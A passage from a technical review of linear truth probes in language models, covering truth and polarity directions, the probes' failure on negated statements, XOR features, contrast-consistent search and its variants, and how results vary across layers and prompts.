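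They found a similar plane in the base version of LLaMA3-8B and in the chat or instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-27B. These models come from three developers, so the plane is unlikely to be an accident of one company's training data. However, t_G separated true from false statements less well in Gemma-7B than in LLaMA3-8B, and a classifier using both t_G and t_P could have been much more accurate in Gemma-7B than one using t_G alone. They left open whether the plane exists in larger models.

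### A flip in a smaller model

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, July 2026), a more recent study by an independent researcher, examined fourteen open models with fewer than four billion parameters. It tested all four kinds of statement, including negated ones, in only one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which dates from 2024.

The test uses four sentences for each fact, a true and a false affirmative one and a true and a false negated one. Vicidomini computed t_A from the affirmative sentences and t_N from the negated ones, each as the difference between the means of true and false statements, then took t_G from their sum and t_P from their difference. Vicidomini calls t_P "the polarity direction", but the difference between two truth directions tracks whether the core proposition is true, so it is t_P in the sense used here.

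At layer 14 of 28, with the test facts held out of training, the results were:

| Direction | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to affirmative statements | affirmative | 0.981 |
| Fitted to affirmative statements | negated | 0.079 |
| t_G | negated | 0.954 |

This is a nearly complete flip, whereas LLaMA3-8B showed a collapse. The cosine similarity between t_A and t_N was −0.415, so the step from false to true in negated statements pointed partly opposite to the step in affirmative ones. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the cosine is (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²), so a cosine of −0.415 means t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G. This is close to the first row of the worked example, where the cosine is −0.38.

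A separate calculation supports the same conclusion. Vicidomini took pairs of sentences, one true and one false, some affirmative and some negated, and subtracted one activation from the other in each pair. Singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, then gave the direction along which these differences were largest. At layer 15, that direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The calculation did not use the polarity labels, and swapping the true and false sentences within a pair would not have changed the direction.

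For perpendicular directions, this method puts the longer one first. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, t_P came first and the affirmative probe flipped on negated statements. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G came first, which suggests that t_G was somewhat longer, and the affirmative probe separated negated statements poorly without reversing them. Both results fit the same criterion. However, the models differ in size, instruction tuning, the relative depth of the layers tested and the facts they were given, so the comparison can't show why t_P was longer in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

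The second dimension appeared only when the data contained both polarities. On 45 pairs of affirmative sentences about facts the model knew, a single direction reached an AUROC of 0.938 at layer 16, and adding a second coordinate lowered it to 0.931. On 250 affirmative pairs from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements with false alternatives, the second coordinate raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.795. The equation predicts this because true and false affirmative statements separate only along the sum t_G + t_P, so affirmative data alone can't distinguish t_G from t_P.

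Other results from the study weaken the case for one truth direction across all topics. A linear probe that could use every direction beat the single direction by 0.051 on the 45 familiar facts. When Vicidomini mixed CounterFact with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, the single direction fell to 0.638, while the full probe reached 0.841. Vicidomini attributes the gap to the truth direction varying with the material, so that a single direction fitted to a mixture is a compromise. All of those sentences were affirmative, so polarity can't account for the difference.

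### Other axes for the same plane

Any two vectors that are not parallel can serve as axes for a plane, and the equation works equally well with other choices. One alternative is to use t_A and t_N, where t_N = t_G − t_P. The equation then becomes

affirmative statements: a ≈ μ_A + τ t_A
negated statements: a ≈ μ_N + τ t_N

This version describes a model with one truth direction for affirmative sentences and another for negated ones, but no general truth direction. Both versions give the same approximate activation for every statement, so they explain the same variance, and results on these four kinds of sentence can't be evidence for one over the other.

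The close match between the principal components and t_G and t_P, with cosines of 0.98 and 0.97, doesn't settle this either. When the gap between true and false is about as wide for negated statements as for affirmative ones, t_G and t_P are perpendicular, and PCA returns them as long as their lengths differ. It would do so even if the model used t_A and t_N internally.

Bürger and colleagues considered using t_A and t_N as axes but rejected them. They found that in LLaMA3-8B, some kinds of true and false sentences, such as number comparisons ("Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven"), separate along t_G but not along t_P. They take this to mean that the model doesn't always treat a sentence as either affirmative or negated. Describing such sentences with t_A and t_N would take an equal mixture of both, whereas t_G alone is enough.

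This argument from simplicity is reasonable, but it makes p in the equation harder to interpret. Number comparisons are grammatically affirmative, so if grammar determined p, p would be +1 and the comparisons should have separated along t_P as well. Therefore p must stand for something the model assigns to a sentence, which grammar predicts only imperfectly. The evidence may also not extend to other models, since the same comparisons did behave like affirmative and negated sentences in LLaMA-2-13B.

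### Exclusive or

Another way of rewriting the equation raises a deeper question about which feature is basic. Write c for the truth value of the core proposition, so that c = τp and τ = cp. Then

a ≈ μ + c t_P + cp t_G

In the first version, t_G carries a simple label (truth) and t_P carries a product of two labels. In this version, t_G carries a product and t_P carries a simple label. The product of two such labels is an exclusive or (XOR), because it depends only on whether the labels are the same or different. Truth is the XOR of the core proposition and polarity, and the core proposition is the XOR of truth and polarity. The four groups of sentences can't show whether the model computes truth from the core proposition or the core proposition from truth.

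As with polarity and the core proposition, a linear probe can read an XOR only if the model stores it along its own direction. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) reports that models store XORs even without an obvious use for them, though one would expect them to store only useful ones. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested that models might do this, and Marks thought the claim absurd and ran the test to disprove it.

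Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, put "Alice:" in front of half the statements in cities and neg_cities and "Bob:" in front of the rest, always giving a statement and its negation the same name. He then trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop. One probe was trained to detect the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not". It was almost perfectly accurate, even though this label has no natural meaning and a model gains nothing obvious by computing it.

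He also centred the affirmative and negated statements separately, which prevents a linear probe from detecting "not". Probes could still recover the XOR of "contains not" with the name and the XOR of "contains not" with truth. t_P follows the second label, so the post had found a readable core-proposition feature about six months before Bürger and colleagues published their equation.

When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read the name and the word "not", but their accuracy on the XOR of the two was no better than 75%. A probe can reach 75% by detecting "Alice or not", which agrees with the XOR in three of the four cases. The XOR must therefore come from something the model learned in training, rather than from random mixing of the inputs alone.

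Others found weaker evidence for the effect. In the discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one commenter tried a similar experiment with a different model on product reviews, using the name and the review's sentiment as the two features. Probes for the separate features were over 90% accurate, but probes for their XOR reached at most 75%. The commenter had low confidence in the result and said the setting was not exactly comparable. Another commenter reported that in Pythia-70m, a very small model, the XOR probe beat the 75% baseline only at the last layer and at one stage of training. Models may therefore often, but not always, represent XORs of unrelated features.

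The post also argues that we should expect linear probes to fail far more often than they do. If a model stores a feature, a context and their XOR along perpendicular directions of equal strength, a probe trained to detect the feature in a single context learns the sum of the feature direction and the XOR direction. In the other context, the XOR term changes sign, and the probe scores 50%. This is the same failure as in the worked example, except that the word "not" can be replaced by any feature that was constant in the training data.

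Probes do often work in new contexts, though. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked well on ones beginning with "Bob:", but a probe trained on affirmative statements worked much less well on negated ones. By the criterion, any direction for the XOR of truth and the speaker's name must be much shorter than t_G, while t_P, the direction for the XOR of truth and polarity, is about as long as t_G or longer.

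Marks suggested that basic features may vary more strongly than XORs. In his PCA plots, the word "not" lay along the first component and the name along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. If this holds generally, the length of t_P is evidence that the core proposition is a basic feature rather than a by-product of storing truth and polarity. This would make sense, because a model has to work out whether Paris is in France before it can determine whether "Paris is in France" or "Paris is not in France" is true.

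The rule would also be consistent with truth being the derived feature. One reply to the post pointed out that a model may need to XOR features with "not" to capture the word's effect. On that account, a model computes truth from the core proposition and polarity because truth is useful, and stores it strongly because it is used often. Another commenter thought that XORs might arise from interference. When two features share some attention heads, each is computed slightly differently if the other is present, and a probe can detect that difference. Interference could explain a weak XOR of "Alice" and "not", but it seems a poor explanation for a t_P that is longer than t_G.

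### Is the general truth direction a single feature?

Even if t_G and t_P are the right axes, t_G might be a sum of several features. When Bürger presented the work on an online forum, a reader asked whether there was evidence that t_G was an elementary feature of the model, and suggested it could be a combination of features such as "true XOR French" or "true and at the end of a sentence". If so, a probe based on t_G might fail on French text the way an affirmative probe fails on negated text.

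The same algebra applies to language. Let z be +1 for English and −1 for French, and suppose that a model also has a direction t_Z that follows τz. If all the training sentences are in English, z is always +1, so the fit can't separate t_G from t_Z, and its estimate of the general truth direction is t_G + t_Z. In French, true and false statements separate along t_G − t_Z, so the probe transfers only if t_G is longer than t_Z. Including both polarities in the training data removes t_P from the estimate but leaves t_Z in it.

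Bürger conceded in his reply that he and his co-authors could not rule out that t_G was a combination of features, because they could not test every possible change in the data. But he argued that it had held up under several large changes. They had estimated t_G from simple statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, and it still worked on new topics, new types of sentence, role-play scenarios in which the model itself lied, and text ending in an exclamation mark. He agreed that it would take tests on many more changes to be confident that t_G was an elementary feature, and he doubted whether elementary features exist at all.

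Each successful test of this kind limits the length of one t_Z. For instance, the German statements that Bürger and colleagues tried make it unlikely that a "true XOR English" direction is longer than t_G in LLaMA3-8B. They don't limit the length of t_Z when Z is a feature that all of the English and German sentences share, such as being short, undisputed and free of any surrounding conversation.

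## Why does contrast-consistent search fail on negations?

The probes described so far learned from statements labelled true or false, and they failed on negations when all of those statements were affirmative. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses no labels. It looks for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation, so its training data can include negations from the start. But when Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on simple statements and their negations, it did little better than guessing.

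### How the method works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows even when people can't supply the right answers. They started from the fact that the answer to a clear yes-no question cannot be both "yes" and "no". They expected few features inside a model other than truth to satisfy this constraint.

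The method first turns each question into a contrast pair, such as x⁺ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ = "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, but the method doesn't use labels that identify which one. A statement and its negation also form a contrast pair.

The model then processes both texts, and the method takes the activation at the last token of each, a⁺ and a⁻. These differ in two obvious ways: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues normalise each half of the data separately, by subtracting its own mean:

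ã⁺ = a⁺ − μ⁺
ã⁻ = a⁻ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean over all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ is the mean over all the "No" texts. In practice the method also rescales the activations, though this was found to be inessential.

A linear probe, p(x) = σ(θ · ã + b), then turns each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

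consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero. Some examples:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
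| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To answer a question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). An average above 0.5 means one answer and an average below 0.5 means the other, but the loss doesn't determine which is which, because the first two rows of the table have the same total. Burns and colleagues therefore score both interpretations on the test set and report the better one.

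This keeps the reported accuracy from falling below 50%, since a probe that is right 30% of the time counts as 70% accurate. Guessing also scores slightly above 50% on average, by about 0.4/√n for n test questions, or four percentage points when n is 100. The rule could even hide the failure on negation, because a probe that got every statement wrong in a test set of negated statements would score 100% if the better reading were chosen for that set.

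Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When the prompt contained wrong answers to earlier questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. CCS was less accurate on GPT-J, at about 62%. GPT-J was the only model in the study in which each token attends only to earlier ones, as in the LLaMA models used in most work on truth probes.

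### The test on LLaMA 30b

Most of the contrast pairs that Burns and colleagues used were long prompts, such as a film review followed by a claim about its sentiment. Levinstein and Herrmann used pairs closer to the method's motivating idea, matching sentences from Scientific Facts and Companies with their negations in NegFacts and NegCompanies. They tried a variety of settings. The probe they reported in detail was not linear but a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units:

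| Layer | Total loss | Accuracy | Mean output, affirmative | Mean output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

The losses are much lower than 0.25, the loss of a probe that always answers 0.5, so training succeeded in minimizing the loss. However, accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% across all training runs, and 50% is the lowest possible score.

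The last two columns show that, at layers 60 and 56, the network gave almost every affirmative sentence a score near one and almost every negated sentence a score near zero. It had learned to detect the word "not". This satisfies both losses perfectly, because every pair contains one sentence with "not" and one without. Such a probe labels the affirmative sentence true in every pair, so its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the affirmative sentence is true or the share in which it is false, whichever is larger. The few points above 50% at these layers may therefore reflect only a slight imbalance in the data.

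At layer 52, by contrast, the network had a loss of 0.013, which means that it gave nearly every pair one score close to one and one close to zero. But the affirmative sentence got the high score in only about 40% of pairs. The network was sorting the pairs by some property, and its accuracy of 50.2% shows that this property was unrelated to truth.

### How "not" survived normalisation

Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised the affirmative and negated activations separately, as Burns and colleagues prescribe. This should have hidden the word "not" from the probe, and it does if the probe is linear. A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation. After normalisation both groups have an average activation of zero, so their average scores are equal and the probe cannot score every affirmative sentence high and every negated one low.

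A network with a hidden layer doesn't have this limit, because it can respond to how the entries of an activation vary together. Normalisation sets each entry's mean and standard deviation but doesn't change the relationships between entries. In notes to the journal version, Levinstein and Herrmann say normalisation was ineffective for probes with a hidden layer, and credit Daniel Filan with pointing out that linear probes could not separate the two groups.

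The two-direction equation suggests one way the network could have recovered polarity. After normalisation, a sentence's position along t_G follows its truth value τ, and its position along t_P follows τp. Affirmative and negated sentences have the same mean and spread along each direction, so no straight line separates them. But the product of τ and τp is the polarity, and a network with one hidden layer can compute that product, at least approximately. Levinstein and Herrmann's results show that the network recovered polarity, but they don't show how. This explanation could be tested by removing the plane of t_G and t_P from the activations and checking whether the network still tells the two halves apart.

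Burns and colleagues used a linear probe, which prevents this particular failure. However, Levinstein and Herrmann report that their linear probes also found low-loss directions that were uncorrelated with truth.

The small size of the dataset may be part of the reason. NegCompanies has only 550 pairs, far fewer than the dimensions of an activation, so a linear probe can usually label the training pairs in almost any pattern and still give the two halves of each pair opposite, extreme scores. Normalisation excludes only the patterns in which the same half of every pair is labelled true. A low training loss on a few hundred pairs is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found any meaningful feature.

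### Two kinds of contrast pair

With enough data and a linear probe, what would CCS find? The answer depends on how the two halves of a pair differ. Take a statement and its negation, and let c be +1 if their shared core proposition is true and −1 if it is false. By the two-direction equation, the normalised activations are

affirmative half: c(t_G + t_P)
negated half: c(−t_G + t_P)

For a linear probe with b = 0, the two probabilities sum to one only when the two scores sum to zero. The t_G terms cancel in this sum, but the t_P terms have the same sign in both scores, leaving 2c(θ · t_P). The consistency loss therefore pushes θ to be perpendicular to t_P. The confidence loss pushes the scores away from zero, which then requires θ to have a component along t_G. In this idealised case, CCS finds a probe that ranks both affirmative and negated statements correctly, without any labels.

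A pair can also consist of two affirmative statements with opposite truth values, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". (The true statement must come first in some pairs and second in others, or normalising each half would remove truth itself.) If τ is the truth value of whichever comes first, the activations are

first statement: τ(t_G + t_P)
second statement: −τ(t_G + t_P)

These sum to zero for every θ, so the consistency loss is zero for every direction in the plane. The confidence loss favours the direction along which the activations vary most, which is t_A = t_G + t_P. A supervised mass-mean probe learns the same direction from affirmative statements, so the CCS probe should also flip or collapse on negated ones under the same conditions.

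So CCS trained on affirmative pairs should also fail on negations, while CCS trained on negation pairs should not. Levinstein and Herrmann used negation pairs and their probes still failed, which means the equation must leave something out.

One candidate is the kind of XOR feature that Marks found. Suppose z is some property of the fact, equal to +1 if the sentence is about a company in North America and −1 otherwise. Both halves of a pair share z, so a direction for z would fail the consistency test, as t_P does. But if the model also stores the product of z and polarity, zp, along its own direction, then the two halves have opposite signs along it, and the scores are consistent and confident. Truth has the same form, since τ is the product of the core proposition and polarity. CCS can't distinguish truth from these other products, so it could find any of them that the model stores instead.

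This could account for the unexplained property at layer 52, although the reported numbers aren't enough to identify it. It would also explain why better normalisation doesn't easily fix the problem. Subtracting the mean of each half removes polarity but leaves the products of polarity with other features, and a method that removed all of those products would also remove truth.

### Why coherence can't isolate truth

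Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the trouble goes deeper than the choice of probe or pairs, because other properties satisfy the same rules of probability as truth. For any statement x and any property P of that statement,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

Suppose a probe detects whether a statement is "true and commonly believed". It gives a true statement that few people believe a probability near zero. If it scores the negation by the opposite condition, that the original statement is false or not commonly believed, the negation gets the remaining probability, near one. The two probabilities are then consistent and confident, but the probe wrongly labels the original statement false.

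To satisfy this identity, though, a probe has to apply "true and commonly believed" to affirmative sentences and a different rule to negated ones. If it applied the same rule to both, it would reject an unpopular truth because few people believe it, and reject the negation because it is false. The two probabilities would sum to zero, and the consistency loss would penalise them. A normalised linear probe can't easily distinguish affirmative sentences from negated ones, so it may not be able to switch rules.

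Another of Levinstein and Herrmann's examples, "most people believe x", avoids this difficulty because negation reverses common belief much as it reverses truth. They add that testing a probe against all the axioms of probability would rule out some properties but would not come close to isolating truth.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a more sweeping result. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and define a probe by

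p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

A probe can output h for a statement and 1 − h for its negation, where h is any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. The consistency loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also 0 because one of them is always 0. The probe therefore has the best possible loss, and its answers are exactly h. Levinstein and Herrmann's probe at the last layer comes close to the simplest case, in which h is 1 for every question.

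A second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. For any such probe and any chosen set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss. The second probe replaces p with 1 − p in both halves of each pair where the first probe's answer differs from the chosen one. This requires a small change to the confidence loss, which in its original form favours low probabilities. For example, the outputs 0.9 and 0.2 have a confidence loss of 0.04, but the flipped outputs, 0.1 and 0.8, have a loss of 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues used a symmetrical version that squares the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.01 in both cases.

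Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. For a linear probe to follow h, the activations must contain a direction along which the two halves of each pair have opposite signs, with h determining which half is positive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, so they also ran experiments to see what the method learns in practice.

One experiment used pairs of prompts that gave the same film review, followed by "positive" in one and "negative" in the other. The researchers added the word "Banana" to half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, at random, and read the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Before the change, CCS and two standard unsupervised methods identified the sentiment of the reviews well. Afterwards, their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. The standard methods now sorted the reviews by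 the added word, and so did CCS in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting point.

The consistency loss allows this result if the model represents the XOR of the word and the label "positive" or "negative", because that value differs between the two halves of a pair. The loss would rule out a feature that represented only "Banana" or "Shed", since both halves contain the same word. The experiment is thus an artificial version of the competition described above, with "Banana" in place of some property of a fact.

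They also added a randomly chosen opinion from a fictional expert, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* and found a weaker effect. In Mistral-7B, most CCS probes still scored at chance on sentiment, but only a few predicted Alice's opinion. They also failed to reproduce a related experiment, in which Alice's opinion was implicit, in any of the three models they tried. The added text can therefore disrupt CCS even when the probes don't learn to predict Alice's opinion.

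### Separating the directions

If several features satisfy the consistency condition, one option is to find them all and inspect them. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, developed a version of CCS that does this. They first trained CCS with each of its losses alone, on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. On the cities dataset, average accuracy was 98% with the confidence loss alone and 70% with the consistency loss alone, compared with 99% for the full method.

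Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Schouten and Bloem prevented that by other means, but the consistency loss alone still did badly. Their explanation is that a probe can easily be consistent along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, because all the scores there are close to zero. The confidence loss steers the probe towards directions with large variation. The sum of the two scores in a pair should be small relative to the scores themselves.

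They turned this idea into a formula. For a direction v of length one, take the squared sum of the two scores in each pair and subtract the squares of the separate scores. What remains, added up over all pairs, is

2 Σ (v · ã⁺)(v · ã⁻)

This is most negative when the two halves lie far from zero on opposite sides. Finding the v that minimises it is an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and needs no random starting point. The calculation gives a complete set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors. Each has an eigenvalue, a number that measures how strongly the two halves oppose each other along that direction.

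Applying the formula to the two-direction equation gives these contributions from each pair:

statement and negation: 2[(v · t_P)² − (v · t_G)²]
two affirmative statements: −2[v · (t_G + t_P)]²

If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, t_G is the best direction for negation pairs and t_P is the worst. For affirmative pairs, the best direction is t_A. This matches the earlier conclusion, and it doesn't depend on how well a probe's training goes.

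Across nine datasets, the method matched CCS wherever CCS gave stable results, including about 99% accuracy on cities and on the Spanish vocabulary set. Where CCS varied between runs, the method fell between its best and worst scores. The eigenvalues also help explain the variation. One unstable dataset, COPA, asks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third, and two of its eigenvalues stood out instead of one. The leading eigenvector tracked whether the event was unpleasant. The next one identified the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run.

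Schouten and Bloem then applied the method to negation. For each city, they took four statements, affirmative and negated, each with the right and the wrong country, and looked for directions along which the four cancel out. Of the three directions they found, the leading eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by the truth of the core proposition, and the third separated affirmative statements from negated ones. This reproduces the structure that Bürger and colleagues had found with labels, and adds the polarity direction.

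Eigenvectors of this kind are always perpendicular, so the result doesn't show that the model's own truth and polarity directions are perpendicular. The calculation also doesn't identify which eigenvector is truth. Schouten and Bloem could identify it by colouring the plotted statements by their known labels, but someone using the method on questions with unknown answers could rely only on the size of the eigenvalues. On COPA, the largest eigenvalue belonged to the wrong feature.

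### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the competing features before training a probe. They averaged the two activations in each pair and grouped similar averages into clusters. They then normalised each half of the pairs separately within each cluster, instead of once over the whole dataset.

Any feature with opposite signs in the two halves, including truth, cancels out in the averages, leaving only features that both halves share, such as "Banana" or "Shed". Within a cluster of "Banana" pairs, the XOR of the word and the label equals the label up to sign, so subtracting the mean of each half removes the XOR.

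This raised the average accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% in Mistral-7B on film reviews with random words added, compared with 94% for logistic regression with labels. It made no difference on a set of claims without added distractions, presumably because there was nothing to remove.

Negation pairs could be a problem for this method. Laurito and colleagues note that it relies on the average of a pair containing no information about the answer. By the two-direction equation, the average of a statement and its negation does contain such information, because the t_G terms cancel but c t_P remains. If t_P is long, the clusters might separate pairs by whether the core proposition is true. Every affirmative sentence within a cluster would then have the same truth value, and the normalisation would remove the truth signal along with the effect of the word "not". Their main experiments used reviews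 and questions with proposed answers, not statements paired with their negations, so they don't settle whether this happens.

### Checking a probe for contradictions

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) kept CCS training unchanged and measured how the finished probe treats opposed statements, an approach they call Polarity-Aware CCS. They used pairs of safe and harmful statements about sensitive subjects rather than factual claims. In one of their datasets, the two statements always differ by a "not". They added "Yes" and "No" separately to each statement, and the probe scored the four resulting texts.

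One of their measures, the Contradiction Index, multiplies the scores of the two texts that end in "Yes", multiplies the scores of the two that end in "No", and adds the two products. It is high when the probe accepts both the statement and its opposite. In their example, the "Yes" texts score 0.85 and 0.88 and the "No" texts score 0.15 and 0.12, so the index is 0.77.

A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least two billion parameters, this changed the average index by 0.32, compared with a difference of only 0.07 between pairs that used negation and pairs that used rewording. The index therefore depends on the meaning of "not" and not just on the presence of an extra word.

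Sadiekh and colleagues say they aim to evaluate probes, not to improve them. The index also can't detect a probe that is consistently wrong. In their illustrative figures, a probe that accepts the safe statement and rejects the harmful one has an index of 0.17, and one that does the reverse has an index of 0.20.

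## Does the failure depend on the layer and the model?

Most of the results so far come from one layer of each model, but a probe trained on affirmative statements can rank false negated statements above true ones at one layer and rank them correctly a few layers later. Marks and Tegmark saw this change in LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers, when they plotted cities and neg_cities at several depths. In early layers, the directions from false to true in the two datasets were opposite. They were at right angles around layer 12 and pointed the same way in later layers.

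The angle between these directions depends on the lengths of t_P and t_G, so the plots suggest that t_P is longer than t_G in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B and that t_G becomes longer at around layer 12. Marks and Tegmark proposed that the model first computes close association and that later layers add a more abstract feature, which correlates with truth in both sets.

Their evidence was a series of plots from one model, without probe scores for each layer. The dependence on depth was easy to miss without negated statements, because the plots for most of their datasets looked much the same from the early-middle to the late-middle layers.

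### A probe at every layer

Poulis and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers), Llama-3.1-8B (32), Gemma-2-2b (26) and Gemma-2-9b (42). They trained their simplest probe on 1,116 statements from cities and scored it on the held-out cities statements and on other sets, including neg_cities.

In Llama-3.1-8B, this probe was almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, it ranked negated statements well.

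Testing only on affirmative statements would not have revealed any of this, because the probe looks equally good on them at layers 7 and 16. Bürger et al. and Bao et al. chose the layer with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. Poulis et al. found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, so it doesn't identify a single best layer either.

To explain the flip, they measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along t_P and t_G at each layer. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of it and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G had the larger share and t_P's was shrinking.

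These shares provide a test of the length criterion, under which an affirmative probe flips if t_P is longer than t_G. The variance along a direction grows with the square of its length, so the shares at layer 7 imply that t_P is about √(0.38/0.1) ≈ 2 times as long as t_G. The criterion therefore predicts a flip at layer 7, and the probe did flip there. At layer 12 the lengths are equal, so the criterion predicts a collapse, and this layer does lie between the layers where the probe flips and those where it works. At layer 16 the criterion predicts transfer.

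The match is encouraging but rough. This simple form of the criterion describes mass-mean probes, but these probes used logistic regression. The equation also fits the early layers less well. At layer 12 the two shares add up to about two thirds of the truth-related variance, similar to what Bürger and colleagues found at layer 12 of the slightly older LLaMA3-8B. At layer 7 they add up to about half, so the other half lies outside the plane.

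Poulis and colleagues report an AUROC near 0 on negated statements for the early probes, which means that these probes follow the truth of the core proposition. The paper says that they mainly capture "sentence polarity", but a probe that detected polarity would have an AUROC of about 0.5 among negated statements. The probes could hardly have learned polarity anyway, since every sentence in their training set was affirmative.

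They also suggest that early probes may capture surface features. This is true in that the probe ignores "not", but grammar and wording alone don't distinguish "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan". By layer 4, the model must already have used something it learned about Paris, even if only which country's name usually appears near it.

### Is the plane a passing stage?

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane of t_G and t_P reflects a transition in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. On this account, Bürger and colleagues happened to pick the layer where the model was halfway from representing the core proposition to representing the truth of the whole sentence. The probe directions support the idea of a transition. For the simpler factual tasks, they differ from one early layer to another and are much more alike across late layers.

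There is good evidence that the balance shifts with depth, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. It is less clear whether t_P disappears. The shares are relative, so t_P's share would also shrink if t_P kept its length while t_G and other truth-related directions grew. This is quite possible because each layer adds to the residual stream, and the core proposition stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A probe trained on affirmative statements would work either way, because it only needs t_G to be longer than t_P.

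The two groups also mean different things by "universal". Bürger and colleagues found the plane in several model families, at one layer in each. Poulis and colleagues found that its two directions change in importance from layer to layer within one model. Both findings can be true if many models pass through the same stage.

A layer that works for a truth probe in one model may be too early in another. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared truth directions for the same statements with and without added context, which is a different change from negation. In all four models tested, the two directions were almost perpendicular in early layers and came closer together in the middle ones. In LLaMA and Mistral, they started to converge around layer 9 and were closest near layer 15. In the smaller Qwen and SmolLM models, they started to converge only at layers 14 to 16 and were closest at layers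 20 to 25.

### Asking whether the statement is correct

Most studies of truth probes give the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also tried putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and they read the activation at the final colon. For cities, neg_cities and pairs of city statements joined by "and", the probe directions for this longer prompt were almost perpendicular to those for bare statements. A probe trained on bare statements was also much less accurate at certain layers when applied to the longer prompt, for both affirmative and negated statements.

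Adding a question to the prompt improved transfer to negation for probes trained on arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", none of which contain "not", and tested them on the three city datasets. At layer 25, the average AUROC was 0.96 with bare statements and 1.0 with the question, so with the question the probes also worked on the negated set. Probes trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly with bare statements but reached an average of 0.96 with the question.

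Probes trained on affirmative city statements had less room to improve, because at this depth they already ranked negated statements well without the question. The comparisons of transfer under different prompts all use layers at least 60% of the way up the model, above the layers where the flip occurs, so they don't show whether asking the question would prevent a flip at layer 7.

Poulis and colleagues varied the prompt to narrow down what caused the change. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. The question wasn't enough by itself, since the probe directions stayed close to those for bare statements when the prompt included the question but not "Answer". When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence." or random words, the directions shifted less than with a real question, and transfer between tasks was much the same as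 for bare statements.

The change therefore seems to require both a question about correctness and a cue to answer it. One explanation is that the activation over "Answer:" encodes the verdict the model is about to give. If the model handles negation correctly, this verdict already accounts for "not", and a probe trained on it should carry over to negated statements. But a probe that reads the model's verdict will also reproduce the model's mistakes.

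### Larger and more capable models

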